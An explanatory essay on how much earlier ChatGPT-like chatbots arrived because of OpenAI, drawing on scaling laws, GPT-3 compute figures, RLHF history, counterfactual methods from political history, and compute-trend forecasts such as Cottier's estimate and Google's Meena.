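# How much earlier did ChatGPT-like systems arrive because of OpenAI?

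## How ChatGPT came about, and the claim that it came years early

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released to the public on 30 November 2022. It writes replies to questions and instructions typed in ordinary language, on almost any subject. It soon became the fastest-growing app up to that time, according to *Timeline of OpenAI*, an online chronology. Google had published the basic design five years earlier, and OpenAI had described its own models in papers that any rival could read. People who follow the field therefore disagree about how much difference OpenAI made. Some think other labs were within months of launching something similar, while others think it would have taken years.

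The dispute is over a counterfactual delay, which is the time between when something happened and when it would have happened without a given actor or decision. Estimating the delay requires defining a ChatGPT-like system. Here it means a publicly available chatbot, built on a large language model, that follows instructions across many subjects about as well as ChatGPT did in November 2022. This excludes chatbots that only a lab's own staff can use, however good they are.

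### What goes into such a system

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training improves these predictions by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this adjustment takes. For each token the model reads, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, had about 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*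 (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports the same total.

A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues text, so it may well follow a question with an answer, but it may also follow it with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers have two main ways of turning a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

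### From the transformer to GPT-3

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that lets a model use every earlier word of a passage when it predicts the next one. Its training can also be split efficiently across many chips. OpenAI was then a nonprofit less than two years old, working mostly on robotics, game-playing and simulated environments. It turned to transformers in 2018 with a model called GPT, and followed it in February 2019 with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

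Other companies were building larger transformers too. Brown and colleagues give the sequence of sizes that led up to their own model:

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | 2018 | 0.1 billion |
| BERT | Google | 2018 | 0.3 billion |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 2019 | 8 billion |
| T5 | Google | 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 2020 | 17 billion |
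| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion |

For about a year before GPT-3, OpenAI's competitors and its main investor set the records for model size. GPT-3 stood out because the increase was so large. It was ten times the size of Turing-NLG, which Microsoft had announced only about three months earlier.

OpenAI had a quantitative reason to take a step that long. In January 2020 its researchers published a study of scaling, the practice of improving a model by raising its size, data and training compute while changing the design little. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and measured each one's loss, a number for how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss fell along smooth curves as size, data or compute rose. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep or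 wide, hardly mattered within broad limits. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, the fit was

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, and the curve showed no sign of flattening over the sizes they tested. GPT-3 is nearly seven doublings larger than GPT-2, so the formula predicts that its loss would be about 30% lower.

The same study also recommended how to divide additional compute between a larger model and more training data. The best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of data only as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a lab following this rule would build a model more than five times larger and train it on nearly twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces very large models such as GPT-3 to this conclusion.

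The prediction was still an extrapolation. The largest model in the study was no bigger than GPT-2, and one cannot tell from a lower loss alone what a model will be able to do. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, tested the extrapolation. Brown and colleagues kept the design of GPT-2, apart from a change in how some layers attend to earlier words, and raised the parameter count more than a hundredfold. The training text grew from 40 gigabytes to 570, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). The loss continued to follow the predicted curve, with at most a slight departure, for two further orders of magnitude of compute.

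Before GPT-3, getting a language model to perform a task well usually meant fine-tuning it on thousands of examples of that task. GPT-3 could often perform well with a few dozen examples in its input and no further training. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4% this way, up from a previous best of 68.0%. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, it scored 71.2%, slightly above a specially trained system that could also look up documents. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it scored 29.9%, well below that system's 44.5%.

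GPT-3 was uneven and clearly not a finished assistant. It affected researchers because the improvement had required so little ingenuity. Participants in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* found it remarkable that such abilities came from just more parameters and more data. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, has described the GPT-3 paper as a turning point for the field. He recalled that around 2011 a computer ten times bigger would have been hard to put to use, because progress depended on better ideas, but after GPT-3 the use for one was obvious.

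### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI had begun working on human feedback before any of this. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a first-hand account, dates the first prototype with language models to mid-2017. The prototype used an older kind of network because transformers had not yet come out, and the results did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a bigger team at the company to fine-tune language models, and it finished its first RLHF project in 2019, alongside the work on GPT-2.

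The method reached OpenAI's main product in early 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human demonstrations and comparisons. People preferred its answers to those of the untuned model. ChatGPT followed on 30 November. It combined a newer base model, from the GPT-3.5 series, with much the same tuning method, this time applied to conversations.

The chat window came about less deliberately. Lenny Bogdonoff, who worked at OpenAI at the time, traces it to WebGPT, an earlier project in which a model used web pages to answer questions. *Inside ChatGPT, keeping the lights on while bailing out the hold* (2026) reproduces his recollection that most of the staff did not see the significance of the chat format, which was competing for attention with code completion and other interfaces. This is one employee's memory from several years later, but if it is right, OpenAI had the parts of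 its most successful product for some time without recognizing them as a product.

OpenAI released ChatGPT thirty months after publishing the GPT-3 paper. Throughout that time rivals could read how OpenAI had built GPT-3, and for roughly the last ten months they could also read about InstructGPT. A rival that trained its own equivalent of GPT-3 a year or two late could still have released a chatbot before ChatGPT if it did everything else faster than OpenAI did. If it only matched OpenAI's pace, it would have needed another two and a half years after finishing its base model.

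### The estimate of three to seven years

The best-known number for the delay comes from an argument about whether OpenAI deserved credit or blame. Andrew Critch (2023) argued in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, that critics were vilifying OpenAI too much. He thought the company had given the public something concrete to talk about when discussing AI risks by releasing helpful but visibly fallible products.

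A commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* disputed this, arguing that OpenAI could not claim the benefits of the public's awakening because something like ChatGPT was going to appear at some point anyway. In the commenter's view, OpenAI had made the awakening happen sooner, and had probably also hastened the arrival of much more capable AI. (The second effect depends on how much AI progress is limited by ideas and how much by the price of computing.) The commenter estimated that if OpenAI had not bet on scaling GPT-2 into GPT-3 and had not invested in RLHF, someone else would have developed ChatGPT-like capabilities 3 to 7 years later. Counting from November 2022, that means between late 2025 and late 2029.

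The argument for the number is that few organisations could have made either bet, and that fewer still would have made it in the near term. The first claim looks weaker. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all trained models several times the size of GPT-2 by early 2020. OpenAI was not unusually rich either. *Timeline of OpenAI* puts its spending on cloud computing in 2017 at $7.9 million, in a year when DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, had total expenses of $442 million. OpenAI could afford GPT-3 only after restructuring in 2019 to take outside capital, including $1 billion from Microsoft, which also supplied the cluster that trained the model. At least a handful of companies could have paid for the same experiment. The case for a delay as long as seven years therefore depends mostly on the second claim, that companies with the means would not have chosen to run it.

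The commenter also argued that ChatGPT was the right milestone, rather than GPT-3 or the later and stronger GPT-4, because it was when the world at large noticed what language models could do. Training a much larger model had been an interesting bet that most of the world ignored, and ChatGPT made it an obvious thing to try. Once anyone had built something like ChatGPT, the commenter could not see another three years passing without a model as impressive as GPT-4. On this view, almost all the uncertainty about OpenAI's influence concerns the period before the first successful chatbot.

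The commenter called the range "just my eyeballing", said they were not very confident in it, and asked for better-informed estimates. The range is useful because it is specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong.

Another participant in the same discussion guessed that Google and others were probably only about six months from releases of their own. That guess is about the world as it stood in late 2022, when Google's researchers had had two and a half years to absorb GPT-3, while the guess of three to seven years assumes that OpenAI never made GPT-3. Both could be right if Google had got so close mostly because of OpenAI's example.

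### Scaling, tuning and release

OpenAI decided to scale the base model, tune it with human feedback, and release the result. Another company might have made these decisions later or not at all. The estimate of 3 to 7 years covers the first two. Each decision requires its own kind of evidence.

For scaling, the relevant facts are the price of computing, how fast the largest training runs were growing before GPT-3, and how soon other labs trained comparable models. Those labs' beliefs also matter, since a company may be able to afford a training run and still think it a waste.

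Tuning required little computing by comparison. How much later it would have come without OpenAI depends on whether other groups were already working on human feedback, and whether a lab could have made a good enough assistant with supervised fine-tuning alone. Delays in scaling and tuning would not necessarily add up, because a lab can work on both at once, as OpenAI did in 2019. If scaling would have come three years late and tuning two, working on them in parallel would put the tuned model three years late rather than five. The failed prototype of 2017 is a reason for some caution, though. Human feedback did not look worth scaling up when the underlying language models were weak, so if labs had been slower to build strong base models, they might also have been slower to take an interest in tuning them.

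Whatever the price of computing and the state of research, a lab with a working chatbot can release it within weeks or hold it back for years, and any delay adds directly to the total. The commenter who estimated 3 to 7 years did not expect much delay at this stage. Google's PaLM had probably been the most powerful language model in the world for a time without becoming a product, but to the commenter that did not look like a stable state. OpenAI's own history gives less reason to expect a quick release. Another reader in the same thread pointed out that the company was already selling access to tuned models before ChatGPT, and safety researchers were using them, but they remained out of reach of the average person. Even ChatGPT's launch may have been a close call. Reece (2025), writing on its third anniversary, pointed to an account by the programmer Simon Willison of how it almost did not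 happen.

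## How to reason about a world without one lab

The guess of a six-month delay is for a world that still has GPT-3, while the guess of three to seven years is for a world without it. Any figure for the delay depends on which of OpenAI's work is removed and which event's delay is being measured.

We can't rerun history without OpenAI, and there are only a handful of labs to compare. Political scientists who study wars and revolutions face much the same problem. Fearon (1991) observed in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that researchers with few cases routinely test a causal claim by discussing an imagined case without the supposed cause. Many historians distrust this method. E. H. Carr dismissed it as a parlour game, partly because people can so easily invent an alternative past that suits their argument. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*,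 Levy (2015) sets out rules for limiting that freedom. He had wars in mind, but several of the rules apply to OpenAI with little change.

### What to remove, and what to wait for

Levy asks that a counterfactual state clearly what changes and what is supposed to follow. He uses the example of whether war would have come in 1914 without the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. It matters whether the assassin fired and missed, killed only the archduke's wife, or never tried, because Austria-Hungary might have responded differently in each case.

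"Without OpenAI" could mean that nobody founded the company in 2015, that OpenAI built GPT-2 but never scaled it into GPT-3, or that OpenAI did everything it did up to November 2022 but did not release ChatGPT.

The milestone needs to be defined with the same care. A GPT-3-class model is the easiest to define. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, part of a series of case studies on how other developers obtained such models, sets the bar at 10^23 FLOP of training compute, about a third of what GPT-3 took, plus enough data to roughly follow the scaling laws. Compute is a flawed proxy, as the paper acknowledges, because a lab can waste any amount of it. A working assistant is a later and vaguer milestone, because someone has to judge how well it follows instructions, and outsiders may not know it exists. A public product comes last, and anyone can check its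 release date.

The choices combine as follows:

| What changes | Wait for a GPT-3-class model | Wait for a working assistant | Wait for a public product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody founds OpenAI | Another lab must decide to scale, perhaps with some of the same people | It must also find a way to tune the model | It must also choose to release it |
| OpenAI never scales GPT-2 | Another lab must decide to scale, with OpenAI's earlier papers to read | It must also tune the model, perhaps using OpenAI's research on feedback | It must also choose to release it |
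| OpenAI withholds ChatGPT | No delay | No delay | The wait ends when OpenAI or a rival releases one |

In the bottom row, OpenAI itself is the company most likely to have released a similar system. It had already trained GPT-4 by the time it launched ChatGPT, and it released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the delay would probably have been months. This is consistent with a delay of several years in the top row.

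The estimate of three to seven years mostly fits the middle row, with OpenAI's investment in human feedback also removed. The estimate's milestone is less clear, because "ChatGPT-like capabilities" could describe an assistant available only to a lab's own staff. But the commenter cared about when the world noticed, which requires a public product.

The middle row also leaves open how long OpenAI holds back. Jeong (2025), in *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography*, treats causal claims in history as claims about variables that could have taken other values. OpenAI's decision about scaling is such a variable, and it had more than two possible values. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-3 by a year and then carried on as before, it would have reached each milestone about a year late, and no rival could have made the delay longer. A delay of three to seven years is possible only if OpenAI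 stays away from large language models for most of that time.

### Why OpenAI would have acted differently

Some alternative pasts are easier to defend than others, and Levy recommends what he calls a minimal rewrite, which changes as little as possible and changes something that could easily have gone the other way. Withholding ChatGPT qualifies, since its launch was a close call. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told *Forbes*, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison 2025). But the pressure to release something would have remained. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, cites a press report that OpenAI launched ChatGPT mainly so that other companies would not upstage it. This pressure is another reason to expect a short delay in the bottom row.

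Supposing that OpenAI was never founded also requires only a small change, since a few people could have failed to agree in 2015. But we then have to trace the effects over the next seven years, and Levy warns that confidence should fall as the chain of events gets longer, because something else could intervene at each link. Without OpenAI, Google might have felt less pressure to publish its research, or another rich founder might have started a similar lab in 2017, but we can't say much about either with confidence.

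Supposing that OpenAI stopped at GPT-2 involves a shorter chain, but the scenario must explain why it stopped. Levy requires the assumptions behind a counterfactual to be consistent with one another, a condition that philosophers call cotenability. When the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, he supposed that other technologies, including the motor car, would have developed in their place. Jon Elster objected that these assumptions were inconsistent, because a society with the technology to build cars could have built railways too.

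How much later ChatGPT-like systems would have arrived depends on why OpenAI didn't scale its models. Suppose OpenAI never scales GPT-2 because Microsoft decides against investing in 2019. Google's budget and opinions are unchanged, so we only need to estimate what Google would have done next. Now suppose OpenAI never scales because its early experiments suggest that larger models are not worth the money. Google's researchers would probably have seen similar results and drawn similar conclusions, so the wait would be longer. An estimate that assumes discouraging results stopped OpenAI has to include their effect on Google as well.

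Levy's rules also limit what a historian may assume about rivals. A historian can reasonably imagine leaders taking an option they overlooked by accident. But if they rejected it because they thought the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, imagining them taking it means changing their beliefs too. Google had enough computing power for a GPT-3 in 2019, but whether it would plausibly have built one soon also depends on why it hadn't.

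Even a well-chosen change may make little difference, because history can return to its old course. Levy quotes McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser, on the 1965 attack on a US base at Pleiku that preceded escalation in Vietnam: "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly." Hardly anyone doubts that another ChatGPT would have come along, but people disagree about when.

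### The earliest rival

Suppose there are n other developers, and t₁, t₂, … tₙ are the dates on which each would have reached the milestone in the altered world. If t₀ is the date on which OpenAI reached it, then the delay is

D = min(t₁, t₂, … tₙ) − t₀

Only the earliest date matters. It makes no difference to the delay if Google would have taken ten years, provided that someone else would have taken two. (If OpenAI could still reach the milestone itself later on, as in the bottom row of the table, its later date belongs in the list too.)

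Nobody knows these dates, so each is better treated as a range of possibilities. The simplest way is to give every lab a constant rate. A lab with a rate of 0.3 per year has about a 2.5% chance of reaching the milestone in any given month, if it has not done so already, and its expected wait is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years. Take three labs with rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. (These numbers are made up.) On their own they would take an average of 10, 5 and 3.3 years. If they work independently, their rates add up to 0.6, and the expected wait for the first success is

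1 / (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 years

This is half of what the fastest lab would need alone. The fastest lab succeeds first in only half of cases (0.3/0.6). Someone who judged that the leading rival was more than three years away and took that as the delay would overestimate it by a factor of two.

In the same model, the probability that nobody has succeeded after t years is e^(−0.6t), which is about 17% after three years and 1.5% after seven. At these rates, a delay of three to seven years has a probability of about 15%.

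Constant rates are a crude assumption. Training a very large model takes months of preparation, so the chance of success in the first few weeks is close to zero. The rates should rise later, as chips get cheaper and more methods are published. If all three rates doubled after the first year, the expected wait would fall from 1.7 years to 1.2.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because AI researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and move between the same employers. If most of them think scaling is a waste of money, most labs will hold back at the same time.

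For example, suppose each lab is equally likely to be keen on scaling or sceptical of it. A keen lab works at five times the rate of a sceptical one, and the average rates are still 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the labs form their opinions independently, there is a good chance that at least one will be keen, and the expected wait is about 2.1 years. If all three share one opinion, their combined rate is either 1.0 or 0.2, so the expected wait is either one year or five, which averages to three. The chance of waiting more than seven years is then about 12%. Each lab's average rate is the same in both cases, but the expected wait is longer when the labs share an opinion because all three are more likely to be sceptical at once.

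In the extreme case, every lab is waiting for the same thing, such as proof that a model a hundred times larger is worth paying for, and adding labs doesn't shorten the wait. So we can't infer much from the number of companies that could have afforded GPT-3 unless we know how much their opinions differed.

### Delays in the parts

Delays in the base model and the tuning method overlap when a lab works on both at once. Suppose OpenAI had both ready at the same time, and that without OpenAI the base model would have come 12 months later and the tuning method 18 months later. A lab that developed them in parallel would have its product 18 months late. The delay would be the sum, 30 months, only if the lab could not start on tuning until it had the base model and then took 18 months longer on tuning than OpenAI did. The actual delay could lie in between, because a lab can test a tuning method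 on small models but may not learn how well it works until it has a large one.

OpenAI published its base model, GPT-3, about twenty months before the tuned version, InstructGPT. In principle, a rival could have trained its base model a year later than OpenAI without falling behind, as long as its tuning method was ready by early 2022. It is hard to judge how much later a rival could really have started, because OpenAI was using GPT-3 to develop the tuning method, and it built ChatGPT on a newer base model.

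Uncertainty pushes in the other direction. Suppose the base model is equally likely to be 0 or 24 months late, and the tuning method, independently, 6 or 30 months late. The average delays are still 12 and 18 months. But the product has to wait for the later part, which is 6, 24, 30 or 30 months late in the four equally likely combinations, an average of 22.5 months. So a product that needs several parts tends to arrive later than the average date for its slowest part. Similarly, a race among several labs tends to finish sooner than the average date for the fastest lab.

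One lab also has to have all the parts. If b is the date on which a lab has a good enough base model, h the date on which it has a tuning method, and r the time it then takes to release a product, the lab's release date is

t = max(b, h) + r

and the minimum over labs comes last. Suppose one lab would have had its base model 12 months late and its tuning method 30 months late, while another would have had them 24 and 18 months late. Picking the best of each gives 18 months, but neither lab could have built an assistant that early. The first would have taken 30 months and the second 24. If the second lab had published its tuning method, the first could have copied it and finished shortly after month 18. Openness among the remaining labs can therefore shorten the delay even if none of them gets any better at research.

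### Rivals that learned from OpenAI

When rivals actually built similar systems is the obvious evidence for when they would have built them without OpenAI, but they knew about OpenAI's work. If another lab took 18 months to match GPT-3 after reading about it, those 18 months don't reliably measure how far ahead OpenAI was.

Statisticians call this problem interference. The standard way to measure the effect of a treatment is to compare those who received it with those who did not, which works only if treating one does not affect the others. In *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025) give the example of advertisements for designer clothes. They call it spillover when a teenager whom the advertiser did not target sees the advertisement because a friend shares it, and contagion when the teenager sees the friend wearing the clothes and wants them too. Similarly,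 a rival lab could have followed OpenAI by using the methods in its papers or by wanting similar results. The distinction matters little for estimating the delay, so "spillover" can refer to both here.

The third possibility, that labs acted alike because of shared causes, does matter. Two friends may buy the same clothes because both already liked them. Bhadra and Schweinberger explain that data from a single point in time cannot show whether the first friend influenced the second, the second influenced the first, or some hidden cause influenced both. Labs had many influences in common, including the transformer and cheaper chips. A list of the large language models that existed in 2022 cannot separate the influence of GPT-3 from these, so the dates when projects began are more useful.

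Both influences affected DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on tuning language models, moved there in October 2019. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022), Irving says that colleagues there began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, well before the GPT-3 paper, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up this work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. He could not tell how much of the effect came from inside knowledge, the paper itself or the publicity that followed.

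If that is right, a lab that matched GPT-3 after 18 months would have needed about 24 months to build a comparable model if GPT-3 had not existed. The correction could be larger, because labs also copied one another, and slowing one down would have given the others less to copy. Cottier's estimate also covers only GPT-3, but without OpenAI, labs could not have learned from GPT-2 or the scaling-laws paper either.

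Spillover can also slow other labs down. Researchers get little credit for repeating a result, so a lab that was close to its own GPT-3 may have moved on to something larger or more novel once OpenAI published. Its actual record would then make it look slower than it was. I expect this effect to be smaller, since a lab that is nearly finished has little to gain by starting again.

An alternative is to ignore what rivals did afterwards and extend the trends from before. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) compares the two approaches. One case is car theft in Buenos Aires after a 1994 terrorist attack, when police began guarding certain blocks. Thieves may have moved to nearby streets, or the police may have scared them away from the whole area. Either way, the nearby streets no longer show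 what would have happened without the police. A forecast based on thefts before the attack avoids this problem without any assumption about how the effects spread.

For OpenAI, the equivalent is a forecast from the growth of training compute up to early 2020. Celli and colleagues consider such forecasts credible mainly in the short term, because these depend on the old pattern continuing. The data before GPT-3 also include GPT-2 and OpenAI's other early work, so the forecast fits a world where OpenAI stops at GPT-2 better than one where it never exists. There were also years of data on model size, but no comparable series for public chatbots.

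Both approaches need assumptions. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a survey of open problems in causal inference, notes that a single experiment reveals the outcomes for only one pattern of treatments, so measuring effects under interference is typically impossible without some added structure. But the approaches have different weaknesses, so it would be informative if they gave similar answers.

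### Where OpenAI's staff would have worked

Without OpenAI, its early staff would have worked at Google, DeepMind, universities or start-ups, and taken their ideas with them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first chief scientist, came from Google and might well have stayed there. An estimate that removes OpenAI but leaves every other lab unchanged omits the work these people would have done elsewhere.

In the example with three labs, suppose OpenAI's researchers would have joined the fastest one and raised its rate from 0.3 to 0.5. The combined rate becomes 0.8, and the expected wait falls from 1.7 years to 1.25. This effect is debatable. Sutskever could have argued for larger language models inside Google, but he would have needed someone there to approve the computing budget. If OpenAI mattered mostly because it brought together people who believed in scaling and let them spend money on it, scattering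 them across larger organizations would have lost much of the benefit.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, among them Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown, who led the scaling-laws and GPT-3 papers. The language models it built soon afterwards are therefore weak evidence of how quickly an independent lab could have matched OpenAI. If nobody had founded OpenAI, Anthropic would not exist in its present form. But if OpenAI had existed and refused to scale GPT-2, some of the same people might have left sooner to do it elsewhere. Anthropic, or something like it, therefore belongs among the rivals in the middle row of the table, not the top row.

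### Hindsight and secrecy

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Levy describes good evidence for this hindsight bias, and notes that events almost everyone once thought improbable, such as the end of the Cold War, can later seem inevitable. Scaling is an obvious candidate for this bias, because after several years in which larger models kept getting better, it is hard to recall why anyone doubted that they would.

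Many did doubt it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written when GPT-3 was the largest neural network ever trained, Gwern reported that GPT-3's continued gains from size had surprised most people, Gwern included, and that many had expected diminishing or even negative returns. Gwern's own surprise is more telling because Gwern was an enthusiast for scaling, but the claim about most people is one essayist's impression rather than a survey result.

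Hindsight makes the delay look too short because rivals seem readier to scale than they were. The best protection is to trust what people wrote or did before May 2020 over what they remember now. Levy adds that imagining alternative outcomes in detail can partly correct the bias. Someone who thinks Google was bound to scale could write down a believable path in which it spends 2020 to 2023 on smaller models tailored to search and translation, then count the unlikely steps it requires.

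Secrecy mostly distorts the estimate in the other direction. A paper's date shows when a lab announced a model, which can be long after the lab trained it. OpenAI held back GPT-3. Cottier quotes a senior member of the company as saying that the model "existed for a long time before the paper came out", meaning months, and that the wait was nerve-racking because another lab might publish first. DeepMind kept its first model of that class unpublished for about a year. If a rival finished its model a year after OpenAI and then waited another year to announce it, the rival would look two years behind. A fair comparison would use the dates when the labs finished training, which outsiders often have to guess.

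How much secrecy matters depends on the milestone. A hidden model can change the estimated date of the first GPT-3-class model or the first working assistant by a year or more. It can't change the date of the first public product, but it changes the explanation for rivals' delay in releasing one. If rivals had good assistants in private, they lacked a reason to release them, and any competitor's public success could have given them one within weeks.

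## What compute trends and forecasts before GPT-3 implied

A forecast based only on evidence from before May 2020 is unaffected by what rivals later learned from GPT-3. The growth of training compute indicates when somebody was likely to train a model as large as GPT-3. Surveys of AI researchers show when they expected machines to write essays, answer questions and do other things that ChatGPT could do. GPT-3 arrived months earlier than the compute trend implied, but its abilities arrived years earlier than most researchers expected.

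### How far ahead of the trend GPT-3 was

Ben Cottier, writing for the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated in 2022 that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than the field would have expected just beforehand. His 90% interval ran from 5 to 17 months. He averaged the results of three methods to get this estimate.

For the first, he used data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) covers the training compute of more than 120 models since the 1950s. Cottier left out GPT-3 and everything after it, took the straight-line trend on a logarithmic scale, and extended it by eye until it reached 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The answer depends heavily on which models go into the trend, so he tried five versions:

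| Models in the trend | Months from GPT-3's publication until the trend reaches its compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Language models since about 2010 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models since about 2015 | 9 | 0.2 |
| All models since about 2015 | 75 | 0.1 |
| All models since about 2010 | 33 | 0.2 |
| Only unusually large models | 22 | 0.1 |

The compute of language models grew about sixfold a year over the longer period and nearly thirteenfold over the shorter one. For all models since 2015 the figure was only about 2.5, which is why that line takes more than six years to reach GPT-3. The weighted average is

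0.4 × 17 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 75 + 0.2 × 33 + 0.1 × 22 ≈ 25 months

A line through the middle of the data describes a typical notable model, though, and the largest models are not typical. Cottier saw that language models often used about ten times as much compute as the line implied for their date. His second method therefore asks when the line reaches a tenth of GPT-3's compute. This happens in late July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. (The main language trend rises by 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, so a factor of ten takes 1/0.8 years, or 15 months, and 17 − 15 = 2.)

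The third input was a remark by a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab. This person thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs towards scaling about a year earlier than they would have gone otherwise, and Cottier counted this as 12 months. He gave the three results weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The 11 months then served as his starting point for the estimate that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months.

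### Problems with the 11 months

About 7.5 of the 11 months come from the trend through the middle of the data, even though Cottier trusted the upper range more. The upper range deserves even more weight than he gave it, because the counterfactual delay depends only on the earliest rival. GPT-3 used roughly 15 times as much compute as the language trend implied for its date, which was not extraordinary, since models that use 10 to 100 times as much compute as their typical contemporaries have been common since late 2015, as Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. If we drop the middle trend and give the upper range a weight of 0.8, the estimate falls to 4 months.

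The 75-month figure also has too much influence. Cottier gave it a weight of only 0.1 because its data were noisy and covered a short period, but it still contributes 7.5 of the 25 months in the first average. Removing it and scaling up the other weights gives a first average of 19 months and a final estimate of about 9 months. It is also the only one of the five figures between three and seven years.

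The interval of 5 to 17 months is too narrow. Cottier took the standard deviation of the four other trend results, 10 months, and used it as a 90% interval around each of his three inputs. If the errors are normally distributed, one standard deviation either side covers only about 68% of cases, and a 90% interval needs about 16 months either side. His calculation also treated the three errors as independent, so they partly cancelled when combined, and he acknowledged that this made the result look too precise. The two trend-based methods use the same data and nearly the same trend line, so they are likely to share errors. If their errors move together and each input has an interval of 16 months either side, the final interval becomes roughly −3 to 24 months. A negative number would mean that GPT-3 came slightly later than the trend implied.

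The researcher's remark is also weak evidence. It is about how much GPT-3 influenced other labs, not how far it was ahead of expectations, and the researcher made it after seeing what GPT-3 could do.

It's harder to say which way the choice of data biases the result. Epoch AI selected notable models, and by 2022 people knew which ones had mattered. The data also include OpenAI's own models, so extending the trend assumes that other labs would have kept up the pace without OpenAI. If OpenAI was responsible for much of the growth, the other labs would have taken longer than the trend implies.

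Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and could have published about four months sooner than it did. The lead would be 15 months if measured from that earlier publication date.

Some of these corrections lengthen the estimated delay in compute and others shorten it, but none brings it close to seven years. The upper end of the widened interval is about two years.

### What Google had already spent

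Google's chatbot Meena is more informative than the slope of any of the trends in Epoch AI's data. Google described Meena in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, and had trained it with about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This was a third of GPT-3's compute and about 11 times what the language trend implied for that January.

Google had gone this far beyond the trend before. Its 2016 translation system used about 350 times as much compute as the trend implied, and a translation model its researchers published in 2014 used about 18 times as much. An estimate based on typical labs is therefore weak evidence about Google, which had the hardware and occasionally used a great deal of it on language.

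GPT-3 used 2.9 times as much compute as Meena. How long Google would have taken to cover that gap depends on the growth rate:

| Growth in the largest runs | Time from Meena to GPT-3's compute | Months after GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times a year | 6 months | 2 |
| 4 times a year | 9 months | 5 |
| 2.5 times a year | 14 months | 10 |

The two higher rates come from Epoch AI, which finds that compute grew by up to nine times a year for notable language models from June 2017, and by about four times a year for the largest AI models of any kind from 2018. The lowest rate is the slow trend that produced Cottier's figure of 75 months. The same growth rate gives a delay of ten months when measured from Meena instead of from the middle of the data.

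All of this assumes that Google would have spent the compute on something like GPT-3, and Meena is a reason to doubt that. It had only 2.6 billion parameters, against GPT-3's 175 billion. At six operations per parameter for each token, 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP is enough for a model of Meena's size to process about 7 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many as GPT-3 did. Google did not have that much text for it, so Meena trained on the same conversations many times. OpenAI's scaling law suggests that a model with 175 billion parameters has a loss about 27% lower than one with 2.6 billion, even if the smaller model has all the data it can use.

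So Google had passed the 10^23 FLOP threshold for a GPT-3-class model without building one. It still needed a much larger network and a broader collection of text, but only modestly more compute than its largest training run had used. OpenAI published the scaling-laws paper, which recommended larger networks, in the same month that Google described Meena. Google would therefore have had this advice and most of the compute even if OpenAI had published the paper and then not built GPT-3. If nobody had founded OpenAI, Google would also have had to discover the benefit of larger networks itself.

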